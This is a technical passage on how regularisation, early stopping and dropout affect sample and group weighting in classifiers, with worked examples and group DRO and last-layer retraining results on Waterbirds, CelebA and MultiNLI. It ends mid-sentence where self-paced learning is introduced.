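Without a penalty, a flexible model can raise the signed scores of all training examples at once, so it never has to fit a low-weight example worse to fit a high-weight one better. Adding the penalty λ‖θ‖² to the loss limits the length of θ. At θ = 0 the logistic loss is 0.69 and the penalty is zero, so the minimum penalised loss is at most 0.69. Since the logistic loss is never negative, λ‖θ‖² is also at most 0.69 at the minimiser. The length of θ is therefore at most about 26 when λ = 0.001 and about 2.6 when λ = 0.1.

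For a linear classifier whose inputs have length 1 or less, no signed score can exceed the length of θ. At λ = 0.1, the penalty limits that length, so the loss on each example stays above 0.07 however long training continues. The model can't fit every example closely, and the weights affect which ones it fits less well. In the two-point example, the slope stops growing, so the boundary stays off centre.

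### Two examples under squared loss

Squared loss makes the effect easy to calculate. Take two inputs x₁ and x₂ that are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and they are at right angles. The first has label +1 and weight 0.9, the second has label −1 and weight 0.1, and the objective is

Σ ½ q_i (θ·x_i − y_i)² + (μ/2)‖θ‖².

The weights q_i add up to 1, so this is the earlier penalty with μ = 2λ. Any part of θ at right angles to both inputs would add to the penalty without improving the fit, so θ = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, and a_i is also the model's output for example i. The objective then splits into a separate piece for each example, ½q_i(a_i − y_i)² + ½μa_i². Setting the derivative of each piece to zero gives

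a_i = y_i · q_i/(q_i + μ).

The table shows what fraction of each label the model fits. The last column gives the score of a new input, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, which is closer to the light example.

| μ | Fitted fraction, weight 0.9 | Fitted fraction, weight 0.1 | Score of the new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.990 | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | +0.14 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.09 | +0.21 |

At μ = 0.001, the shortfall on the light example is about nine times that on the heavy one, but both are too small to affect the prediction, and the new input gets the label of the light example, which is closer. At μ = 0.1, it gets the label of the heavy example instead. When μ is very large, θ is close to (1/μ)·Σ q_i y_i x_i, so the prediction is a vote in which each training example counts in proportion to its weight and its similarity to the new input.

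Both training examples stay on the correct side at every μ, because orthogonal inputs don't interfere with each other. For general inputs, Zhai and colleagues give the solution

θ = θ⁰ + (XQXᵀ + μI)⁻¹ XQ(Y − f⁰(X)).

The columns of X are the training inputs, Q is a diagonal matrix of the weights, I is the identity matrix and Y holds the labels. Training starts from θ⁰, where the outputs are f⁰(X), and the penalty applies to the distance from θ⁰. If everything starts at zero, some algebra turns this weighted ridge formula into

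θ = X(K + μQ⁻¹)⁻¹ Y,

where K = XᵀX contains the inner products between the training inputs. The weights now appear in only one place, where they add μ/q_i to the i-th diagonal entry of K. As μ shrinks to zero this term disappears. If the inputs are linearly independent, θ then tends to XK⁻¹Y, whatever the weights.

Similar inputs with opposite labels do interfere. Suppose the two inputs are only 26 degrees apart, so their inner product is 0.9. With equal weights and μ = 0.1, their scores are +0.33 and −0.33, both on the correct side. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the scores become +0.77 and +0.42, so the model misclassifies the example with the smaller weight. Swapping the weights makes it misclassify the other one. If μ is below about 0.024, the model classifies both correctly under either weighting.

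### A cap on each example's influence

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that minimises a squared penalty plus the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), which is zero once the signed score z reaches 1. Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2013), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, describe the weighted version, which minimises

½‖θ‖² + C Σ w_i max(0, 1 − z_i).

Dividing the earlier penalised objective by 2λ gives the same form, with C = 1/(2λW), where W is the sum of the weights. A large C therefore means a weak penalty.

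The problem has an equivalent dual form with one unknown α_i for each training example. It minimises

½ Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j y_i y_j (x_i·x_j) − Σ α_i

subject to 0 ≤ α_i ≤ C·w_i and Σ α_i y_i = 0. The classifier is f(x) = Σ α_i y_i (x_i·x) + b, where b is an intercept, so α_i measures the influence of example i. The sample weight puts a cap of C·w_i on this influence. How close an example gets to its cap depends on its signed score:

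- If z_i is above 1, α_i is zero.
- If z_i is exactly 1, α_i can be anywhere from zero to the cap.
- If z_i is below 1, α_i equals the cap.

Examples with z_i below 1 violate the margin, even if they are on the correct side of the boundary, and each has as much influence as its weight allows. Raising the weight of an example whose influence is below its cap does not change the classifier. Lapin and colleagues prove that many different weightings lead to the same classifier, including one in which each weight equals α_i, so that all examples without influence have weight zero.

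In the example with points at −1 and +1, suppose the negative point has weight 1 and the positive point has a larger weight. The condition Σ α_i y_i = 0 forces both points to have the same α, so only the negative point's cap can bind. Without caps, α would be 0.5, so the caps make no difference when C is 0.5 or more, and the boundary is halfway between the points. At C = 0.3 the boundary is at −0.67, and below C = 0.25 it passes −1, so the SVM misclassifies the negative point. These boundaries are the same whether the positive point's weight is 2 or 256.

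With equal weights and C = 0.3, every boundary from −0.67 to +0.67 has the same total cost, and even a slight difference in weight moves the solution to one end. Lapin and colleagues show that such ties occur exactly when the weights on the two sides balance, and note that the software then has to pick a boundary by some rule, such as taking the midpoint.

If the data are separable, the caps stop binding once C is large enough. *Cost-sensitive Support Vector Machines* (Masnadi-Shirazi, Vasconcelos and Iranmehr, 2012) points out that the weighted SVM then becomes the ordinary one, with its boundary midway between the classes. To fix this, the paper changes the hinge loss so that one class gets a larger margin. If the data are not separable, some examples violate the margin at every C, so their weights always have an effect. The *SVM* page in the scikit-learn library's documentation describes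 sample weights as rescaling C and warns that the effect is often subtle.

### The same balance for the logistic loss

The logistic loss has a smoother version of the cap. At the minimum of the penalised loss, the slope of the penalty and the slope of the weighted loss cancel. For a linear classifier without an intercept, this gives

θ = Σ α_i y_i x_i, with α_i = C·w_i·p_i and p_i = 1/(1 + exp(z_i)).

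Here C is again 1/(2λW), and p_i is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong class for example i. A badly misclassified example has p_i close to 1, so it has nearly its maximum influence. An example on the decision boundary has half its maximum influence, and one classified correctly with high confidence has almost none.

This condition also explains why a weak penalty lets the weights lose their effect. As in the two-point example, a rise of about 5.5 in a large signed score offsets a 256-fold weight, so α_i stays the same and the boundary hardly moves. When λ is large enough to keep all scores below 3, the score can't rise that much, so the heavier example has to gain influence. Unlike in the SVM, no value of λ makes the weights irrelevant.

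### How much fit the penalty has to cost

Zhai and colleagues prove that a penalty too weak to raise the training loss noticeably can do little to restore the effect of the weights. Their theorem for squared loss compares two very wide networks that start from the same parameters, one trained with weights and a penalty and the other with neither. If the first network's unweighted training loss eventually stays below ε, then for any input of length 1 or less, the two networks' outputs differ by at most a constant times √ε, plus a term that vanishes as the width grows.

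The square root is easy to derive for a linear model. Both solutions differ from the starting point by a linear combination of the training inputs, so they also differ from each other by one. The inner products of this last difference with the training inputs are the residuals, the amounts by which the penalised model misses the labels. If the average loss on n examples is below ε, the vector of residuals is shorter than √(2nε). The difference between the two parameter vectors is therefore shorter than √(2nε/κ), where κ is the smallest eigenvalue of K, and the two models' outputs on any input of length 1 differ by less than the same bound.

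For the two orthonormal inputs, κ is 1 and this bound is 2√ε. At μ = 0.001 the training loss is about 0.000025, so the weights and the penalty together can't change the score of any new input of length 1 by more than 0.01. For the two similar inputs, κ is 0.1 and the bound is 6.3√ε. So weights can have more effect at the same training loss when examples with different labels are similar.

The theorem depends on ε being the *unweighted* training loss. A model can have a low weighted loss and still make large errors on examples with small weights. The theorem doesn't apply in that case, and those errors are where weighting can change the model.

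For the logistic loss, the corresponding theorem compares the penalised network with the max-margin classifier of a linear model that approximates the network near its starting point. This classifier does not depend on the weights. If the training loss stays below ε, with ε less than 1/4, the two agree on every input to which the max-margin classifier gives a score larger in size than

c/√(−ln 2ε),

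for some constant c, again with a sufficiently wide network. This guarantee tightens very slowly. Halving the threshold from its value at ε = 0.01 requires a training loss of 0.00000008. So the theorem leaves room for weights to change the class of inputs near the boundary even when the training loss is tiny.

Zhai and colleagues also added a penalty to their experiment with six images of handwritten digits. At μ = 0.1 the training loss still fell to zero, and plain ERM, importance weighting and group DRO still converged to the same parameters. At μ = 10 the loss stayed above zero and the three solutions differed. These values of μ aren't comparable with those in the two-example calculation, because inputs s times as long need a penalty s² times as strong for the same effect. In Vo's experiment with separable points, a squared penalty made little difference to the boundary after 10,000 epochs,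 as we would expect if the penalty was too weak.

### Stopping early

Early stopping means ending training before the loss reaches its minimum, usually when the error on held-out data stops falling. It limits how far the parameters can move without adding a term to the objective. With very small steps, gradient descent moves at most √(t·D) from its starting point, where t is the number of steps times the step size and D is the drop in the loss. For the logistic loss and a start at zero, D is at most 0.69, so the length of θ is at most √(0.69·t). The penalty λ‖θ‖² gives the same limit when λ = 1/t.

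For the two orthonormal inputs, gradient descent with very small steps gives

a_i = y_i·(1 − exp(−q_i·t)).

The model learns a heavy example faster than a light one, so stopping training early leaves the heavy example better fitted. At t = 1, the model has fitted 59% of the heavy example's label and 10% of the light one's, compared with 47% and 9% under the penalty μ = 1/t = 1. At t = 10, it has fitted 99.99% and 63%, compared with 90% and 50% under μ = 0.1. By t = 1,000, it has fitted almost exactly 100% of both labels, and the weights no longer have any visible effect.

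Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compare early stopping with the penalty for unweighted linear regression. Along a direction in which the data have variance s, stopping at time t fits a fraction 1 − exp(−ts) of the least-squares solution, and a penalty of strength λ fits a fraction s/(s + λ). With λ = 1/t, they prove that the expected squared error of the early-stopped parameters is at most 1.69 times that of the penalised ones, whatever the inputs. If both methods use their best settings and the errors are averaged over the possible true parameters, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22. The proof assumes that all labels are equally noisy, but weighting by q_i multiplies each input and label by √q_i, which also rescales the noise, so these numbers don't automatically hold for weighted training.

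Using a penalty and early stopping together can be redundant. For linear regression, *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) proves that stopping early helps when the penalty is weak but no longer helps once it is strong enough. In its simulations with weak penalties, stopping at the right time gave about the same error as training to the end with the best penalty. Most theory for logistic regression has concerned the limit of long training, but *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) cites work by Wu and colleagues that bounds the excess loss of early-stopped training at a rate of d/n in some well-specified settings, where d is the number of parameters.

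The resemblance is weaker in networks with several layers. In the simplified two-layer network of Zhao and Thrampoulidis, progress on each distinction between classes follows an S-shaped curve, which gets closer to a sudden jump as the starting parameters get smaller. If training stops between two jumps, the network has learned almost nothing of the slower distinction, instead of partly fitting both.

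### Why dropout may not limit the parameters

Dropout is also a form of regularisation, but it doesn't always keep parameters small. Helmbold and Long (2014), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, study linear classifiers with the logistic loss and define the dropout penalty as the amount by which randomly removing features raises the expected loss. If the classifier uses a single feature, this penalty stays below 0.69 no matter how large the feature's parameter becomes. When dropout removes the feature, the score is zero, so the loss is 0.69 whatever the parameter's size.

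With two features, the dropout penalty usually grows without limit as their parameters grow. Suppose one feature favours the right class, the other favours the wrong one, and the first has the larger effect on the score. When dropout removes the first feature, the score favours the wrong class, and the loss rises with the size of the second feature's parameter.

Helmbold and Long prove that training with dropout has a unique, finite solution exactly when no single feature is perfect. A perfect feature never points to the wrong class, though it may be zero on some examples. For linear classifiers, Xu and colleagues' statement that dropout does not stop the parameters from growing is therefore true only if such a feature exists. A deep network learns its own features, so it may be able to create perfect ones, which would fit Byrd and Lipton's finding that dropout didn't restore the effect of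 the weights.

Dropout and the squared penalty also differ when a network has several layers. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) notes that multiplying one layer's parameters by a constant and dividing another layer's by the same constant does not affect dropout. This rescaling does change the squared penalty, because the penalty depends on the size of the parameters.

### When restoring the weights lowers the test error

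Making the weights matter again doesn't necessarily improve the classifier, because the penalty also changes the margins. Xu and colleagues prove a bound for fully connected networks that includes both effects. With high probability, for a given γ > 0, the error on the target population is at most

(1/n) Σ η_i·1[m_i < γ] + A·√E[η²]/(γ·√n) + a small remainder.

Here η_i is the true importance weight of example i, which may differ from the weight used in training. The margin m_i is the signed score after dividing θ by its length, and 1[m_i < γ] is 1 when m_i < γ and 0 otherwise. The constant A depends on the depth of the network and the length of the inputs. The first term is the importance-weighted share of examples with margins below γ, so it never falls as γ rises. The second term falls as γ rises and grows with the average squared importance weight, as in the bound of Cortes and colleagues.

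If a model fits every training example, setting γ to its smallest margin makes the first term of the bound zero. Training with a vanishing penalty makes that margin as large as possible, so a strong penalty cannot increase it. A strong penalty can therefore improve the bound only by increasing the margins on most of the importance-weighted data at the expense of the margins on the rest.

Suppose the second term is 0.02/γ and the max-margin classifier gives every example a margin of 0.1. If we ignore the remainder, the classifier's bound is 20%. The table shows three possible results of training with weights and a strong penalty.

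| Importance-weighted share with small margins | Margin of the other examples | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 13% |
| 5% | 0.12 | 22% |
| 15% | 0.25 | 23% |

In the second row, the other margins grow too little to offset the harm from the sacrificed examples. In the third row, the sacrificed examples are too important in the target population, which is likely if the training weights were wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that a strong penalty may not help generalisation even though it restores the effect of the weights. We can't tell from the bound whether it helps a particular network, because a classifier with a higher upper bound may still have a lower test error.

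A weak penalty works better when the labels are clean and the classes are well separated in the target population too. A classifier can then be right about both low-weight and high-weight examples, so giving up margin on some of them gains little. A strong penalty helps more when examples with different labels look alike, or when the max-margin boundary favours a class that is common in the training data but less common in the target. In the calculation with two similar inputs, the penalty made the model override the label of the low-weight example, and it would do so even if the low weight were wrong.

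Even correct weights may need adjusting once they take effect. *Thumb on the Scale* studies linear models that are too small to fit every example, with squared loss and normally distributed inputs in each class. Let π be the share of the rare class, r the ratio of common to rare examples, and δ the number of parameters per training example. The weight on the rare class that gives both classes the same error rate is

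r + (r − 1)·δ/(2π − δ).

If the rare class makes up 20% of the data, r is 4. With very few parameters per example, the best weight is also 4, but it rises to 7 at δ = 0.2 and 13 at δ = 0.3. From δ = 0.4 onwards, no finite weight makes the error rates equal. The analysis covers models without a penalty, but a penalty also limits how closely a model can fit its examples, so the best weights for a large penalised model probably depend on λ as well.

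## What experiments with strong regularisation found

The theory does not settle whether a strong penalty helps a weighted network on real data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, using three datasets in which a shortcut works for most examples but fails for a rare group.

The first dataset, Waterbirds, consists of images of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto other backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so a network can get most images right from the background alone. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and a network can use sex as a shortcut because few of the men are blond. MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows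 from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "never" and "nothing", so a network can learn to treat these words as a sign of contradiction.

| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 pairs where the second sentence follows and contains a negation |

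### Training on the worst group

Group DRO (short for distributionally robust optimisation) minimises

max_g L_g(θ),

where L_g is the average training loss on group g. This maximum is also the highest loss over all populations that mix the groups in any proportions, because an average can't exceed its largest part. The method therefore suits a target population whose mix of groups is unknown.

The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group. At each step it draws an example, multiplies the weight of that example's group by exp(η·loss) for a small η, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then takes a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's weight. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have constant losses of 0.1 and 1.1. With η = 0.01, the second group has e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of the first after 100 draws from each.

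For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed set of weights would give the same solution as group DRO, although finding those weights is as hard as running group DRO. For neural networks, such weights need not exist. A simplified version of their counterexample has two groups and three candidate models, whose losses on the two groups are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). Group DRO picks the third model because its worst-group loss is the lowest. Minimising a weighted average never picks that model, because the smaller weight is at most 0.5, so one of the first two models always has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, compared with 0.6 for the third.

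### Strong penalties and early stopping

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on MultiNLI. By default, the image networks had a squared penalty of λ = 0.0001 and trained for 300 epochs on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. BERT had dropout and no squared penalty. The strong penalties were λ = 1 for Waterbirds and λ = 0.1 for CelebA. With early stopping, the image networks trained for one epoch and BERT for three. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

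| Dataset and regularisation | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, default | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, default | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, default | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

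At the default settings, every network classified at least 99% of its training examples correctly, even in the worst group. The low worst-group test accuracies therefore come from a large generalisation gap in the rare groups. ERM's average test accuracy, between 82.5% and 97.3%, does not reveal this problem.

A strong penalty without reweighting greatly reduced accuracy on the worst group. On Waterbirds, ERM with λ = 1 misclassified 36 of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land. These errors lower average training accuracy by only 0.75 percentage points, so correcting them would do little to improve an objective that counts all images equally. Group DRO with the same penalty correctly classified 97.5% of the training images in its worst group.

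On CelebA, both group DRO and strong regularisation were necessary, since group DRO at default settings did no better than ERM. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as similar at default settings on all three datasets, but on Waterbirds group DRO was already 17 points ahead, although both networks fitted every training image. That gap is large compared with the standard error of each figure, which is about 2 points given the limited size of the test set. The weights may still have some effect after 300 epochs with a small penalty.

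The gains came with a small drop in average accuracy. With early stopping, group DRO's average test accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than ERM's.

Sagawa and colleagues tried seven strengths of the squared penalty on BERT, from 0.01 to 10, and none gave better worst-group accuracy than no penalty. Early stopping, another form of regularisation, raised BERT's worst-group accuracy by 11 points under group DRO.

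### Fixed weights and an adjustment for group size

Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with the usual fixed weights, which are inversely proportional to group size. They applied these weights by sampling each group equally often. For every method, they searched over penalty strengths and stopping times and kept the network with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data.

| Dataset | ERM | Fixed weights | Group DRO |
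|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Fixed weights produced most of the improvement on the image datasets but none on MultiNLI, where Sagawa and colleagues report that the network overemphasised the rare group and did worse on the others. Group DRO avoids this because it stops adding weight to a group once another group has a higher loss.

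Part of group DRO's lead on Waterbirds may come from an extra feature. Even with a strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an allowance for group size and minimised

max_g [ L_g(θ) + C/√n_g ],

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g. As in structural risk minimisation, the added term estimates how far the training loss falls short of the true loss. With C = 2, the allowance is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and about 0.03 for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. Training then has to push the loss of the small group 0.23 lower before the two count as equal. In ERM the same terms would add up to a constant and change nothing.

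With a strong penalty, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. At C = 4 the adjustment was too strong, and the small groups did better while the large ones did worse. Without the adjustment, no group DRO run on Waterbirds in the earlier table reached the 88.0% achieved with fixed weights, although those runs didn't use the wider search. The adjustment can't explain the lead on MultiNLI, where Sagawa and colleagues didn't use it.

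The method needs a group label for every training example, but the labels don't have to be perfect. In one CelebA run, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the sex label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM with the same penalty.

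### Benchmarks where reweighting rarely helped

Reweighting did less well on broader benchmarks. Zhai and colleagues cite two from 2021, DomainBed (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz) and WILDS (Koh and colleagues), which compared methods of this kind with ERM on many realistic tasks. In most cases, none of the methods beat ERM.

These results are stronger evidence against elaborate methods than against balancing. According to *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), the ERM that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found hard to beat was itself balanced across groups. DomainBed also tests classifiers on domains missing from the training data, and no weighting of the training groups can be relied on to represent a new domain, whatever the regularisation penalty.

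In Vo's small replication, the squared penalty that restored the effect of weighting on balanced classes didn't help the weights correct for a rarer class. The penalty (λ = 0.001) was 100 to 1,000 times weaker than the ones that worked for Sagawa and colleagues, though the networks are too different for an exact comparison. On the half-moon data with a 10:1 imbalance, weighting made a small neural network as accurate as one trained on balanced data, so the failure on images doesn't extend to every flexible model.

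### Whether networks learn the correct labels first

Wrong labels, like rare groups, are a reason to keep a network from fitting every training example. If networks learned the correct labels first, stopping training early would prevent them from fitting most of the wrong ones.

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR10. Validation accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, then fell as they fitted the random labels.

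Their explanation is that correctly labelled examples share patterns, while each random label has to be learned separately. To test it, they trained 100 networks for a single epoch from different starting points. On real data, almost all the networks classified certain examples correctly and certain others incorrectly. When the images were random noise, the share of networks that classified each example correctly varied no more than chance would produce.

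A small artificial experiment in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) shows the same order even more clearly. It had 100 training examples, and each label had a 10% chance of being flipped. Accuracy on the mislabelled examples, measured against their flipped labels, first dropped to zero, so the network was giving all of them their true class. It rose only later, as the network memorised the errors.

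But networks don't always fit the correct labels first. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks learning modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, like the hours on a clock) fitted the wrong labels faster than the correct ones at the start of training. A three-layer network trained on MNIST showed a similar early pattern. Every training step in these runs used the whole dataset, and the proposed explanation is that a wrong label can then influence each step more than a correct one. Stopping such a run early could leave a network that has fitted more of the wrong labels and learned less of the underlying rule.

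### Whether stopping early keeps the errors out

Even if a network learns the correct labels first, learning the wrong ones afterwards may not make it a worse classifier. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks without weight decay on CIFAR10 images: 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with their true labels, plus 1,400 cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. They tested the networks on new images of cats and dogs.

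In small or shallow networks, the test error eventually rose as the network fitted the cars' random labels. In larger and deeper networks it hardly rose, and the best test result came after the network had fitted every random label. The pattern was similar with cross-entropy loss and data augmentation, and when randomly labelled cats and dogs replaced the cars. The test with cats and dogs matters because a network might easily store arbitrary labels for cars without affecting its predictions for cats.

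Arpit and colleagues used smaller or shallower networks, which may explain why validation accuracy fell in their experiments. However, wrong labels can still harm a network that gains nothing from early stopping. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the final test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also analyse a simplified model in which the best stopping time has an exact answer. A share ε of the labels is random and the rest follow a linear rule. The learner is a kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and each training input. In high dimensions its kernel matrix splits into a linear part, which learns the rule, and a higher-order part, which adds a constant to the diagonal. A squared penalty also adds a constant to the diagonal. Let b be the size of the higher-order part and ℓ the strength of the penalty, both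 relative to the linear part. Stopping early lowers the test error exactly when

b + ℓ < π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

The right-hand side is 1.45 with 20% random labels and 5.28 with 50%. When b = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, training to the end without a penalty makes the test error worse. With a penalty of ℓ = 0.95, the test error falls until the end of training and reaches the lowest value possible for any kernel of this family at any stopping time. Stopping early without a penalty never quite reaches that value when b = 0.5. A kernel with b = 1.45 reaches it without a penalty, while fitting every random label exactly.

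In this model, a well-chosen penalty is slightly better than stopping early, and a suitable kernel makes both unnecessary. The model has a fixed kernel, whereas real networks learn their features. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open how large networks come to behave like the suitable kernel.

### Penalties against memorising

Arpit and colleagues tested whether regularisation can stop a network from fitting random labels without harming what it learns from real ones. They trained separate networks on CIFAR10 with true labels and with fully random labels, using several kinds of regularisation at many strengths. Dropout worked best, especially when combined with adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to the training set. Dropout greatly reduced the share of random labels that the networks fitted, while validation accuracy on the real data stayed about the same.

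This qualifies the result of Zhang and colleagues, whose ImageNet network fitted 91% of the random labels despite dropout and weight decay at the usual strengths. Arpit and colleagues tried dropout rates of up to 0.9. But no network in this comparison was trained on a mix of correct and random labels, so the comparison doesn't directly show that dropout makes a network ignore the wrong labels in such a mix.

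Dropout did not restore the effect of sample weights in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. A regulariser that helps with wrong labels, as dropout can, may therefore do little for a rare group.

The wrong labels in all these experiments were random. If doctors consistently record one recognisable kind of cancer as benign, the errors form a pattern, and a network can learn it as early as any other pattern. Early stopping and dropout are then unlikely to help.

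### Discarding examples and retraining the last layer

Later work has found ways to help rare groups that don't depend on a strong penalty. The simplest is to discard examples from the large groups until all groups are the same size. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* describes work from 2020 in which this lowered the error on rare groups in networks large enough to fit all their data, while giving the rare groups more weight did not. Once the groups are equal in size, the remaining examples can have the same weight, so the method doesn't depend on weights that can lose their effect.

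Another method retrains only the last layer, which is a linear classifier on the features from the earlier layers. It first trains the whole network on all the data by ERM, then retrains the last layer from scratch on a held-out set. If the held-out set has equally many examples of each group, the method is called deep feature reweighting. It relies on the network having learned features of both the bird and the background, even though the original last layer depends too much on the background.

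Researchers had also been puzzled to see gains from held-out sets as unbalanced as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) report measurements that did not support their first hypothesis, that the fresh data let gradient descent find a better max-margin classifier. Even after ten times the usual number of steps, the last layer had not converged to the max-margin classifier, and the size of a group's smallest margin was only weakly related to its test accuracy.

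Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of rare to common examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the first stage of training and for the held-out set. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the first-stage data. The resulting worst-group accuracy was close to that of a whole network trained at the same ratio. They conclude that earlier gains came mainly from implicit balancing, where a method balances the held-out data better across groups without using group labels, for instance by giving more weight to examples on which the first network did poorly.

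The method used to balance the data also affects accuracy. Hill and colleagues compared discarding examples, drawing rare classes more often and giving them more weight in the loss. The last two are equivalent on average. Training a whole network with class weights gave very poor worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but retraining its last layer on class-balanced data raised that accuracy to match the best network trained as a whole. They retrained the layer without an explicit penalty. On MultiNLI, whose classes are balanced from the start, no version of retraining beat ERM.

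Weights can work in the last layer without a penalty because it often has too few parameters to fit every held-out example. In the theory of *Thumb on the Scale*, weighting also does better than discarding data. When the rare class makes up 20% of the examples, there are five examples per parameter and the class centres are 4 standard deviations apart, the best weight gives both classes an error of 5.5%. Discarding common examples until the classes are equal in size leaves only two examples per parameter, and the error rises to 9.1%.

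*Thumb on the Scale* also tests its formula for the best weight by retraining on CelebA to recognise straight hair, which 21% of the people have. Three dimensions capture 99% of the variation in the last layer's many inputs. With 20 retraining examples, the formula gives a weight of about 5.3, while the ratio of the class sizes is 3.8. Using the heavier weight led to a much lower error on the worse class than using the ratio.

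### How the 2019 results have held up

Group DRO remains competitive, but the gap between it and simple weighting has narrowed. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) collects worst-group accuracies for several methods, and its group DRO figures for the first three datasets are those of Sagawa and colleagues. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments, and the task is to detect the toxic ones. Just Train Twice gives more weight to examples that a first network misclassified, and it needs group labels only for validation.

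| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed group weights | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 70.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |

Fixed weights now beat ERM's 66.4% on MultiNLI, and on CivilComments they do about as well as group DRO, given standard errors of about 2 points. Fixed weights therefore failed on MultiNLI in 2019 at least partly because of how Sagawa and colleagues trained that network.

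Last-layer retraining can't always replace group DRO. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares the two on small training sets, mostly of 800 images. Group DRO generally corrected more of the errors but took longer to train. On one dataset it raised accuracy in the rare groups from almost zero to about half, while accuracy in the common groups fell somewhat. In *Corner Cases* (2025), where the hard cases are objects of unusual size or position, retraining the last layer helped only slightly on the hardest group. Retraining also worked less well the longer the original network had trained, so early stopping may matter even for a method that needs no penalty.

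Two recent papers add limited evidence. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 57.3% to 80.8% without group labels for training. The method predicts which examples belong to the rare groups and samples them more often. It flagged about twice as many examples as the rare groups contain, yet accuracy on the common groups fell by only one or two points. This result comes from a single run on one dataset. *STaR-DRO* (2026) reports that group DRO gave a lower validation loss than ordinary fine-tuning on a language model with 70 billion parameters. A variant that limits how much weight any group can gain lowered the loss of each group by a further 34% on average.

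## Penalties on the weights themselves

The weights so far came from counts, from density ratios or, in group DRO, from a rule that raises the weight of the group with the highest loss. A training method can also choose the weights and the classifier together to minimise the weighted loss, but this fails unless something restrains the weights.

### How learned weights collapse

For example, a classifier with a single parameter θ could give each of five lesions the score θx, where x measures how irregular the lesion looks compared with the average.

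| Lesion | x | Recorded label | y·x |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a typical cancer | 2 | malignant | 2 |
| B, a typical benign lesion | −2 | benign | 2 |
| C, a mildly irregular cancer | 0.5 | malignant | 0.5 |
| D, a cancer that nobody biopsied | 1 | benign | −1 |
| E, a rare kind of cancer that looks regular | −1 | malignant | −1 |

Any positive θ agrees with the labels of A, B and C and disagrees with those of D and E, so its training error is 40% with equal weights. If training can also choose the weights, provided they are non-negative and add up to 1, it can put a third on each of A, B and C and nothing on D and E. This makes the weighted error zero, and the weighted logistic loss tends to zero as θ grows. But a negative θ, which classifies irregular lesions as benign, also has zero weighted error if D and E share all the weight, so a low weighted loss is no longer a reason to choose a classifier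 over its opposite. If the weights don't have to add up to a fixed total, setting them all to zero gives any classifier a loss of zero.

### Self-paced learning

Self-paced learning avoids the collapse by rewarding total weight. In the version of Kumar, Packer and Koller, in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, each example has a weight v_i between 0 and 1, and training minimises

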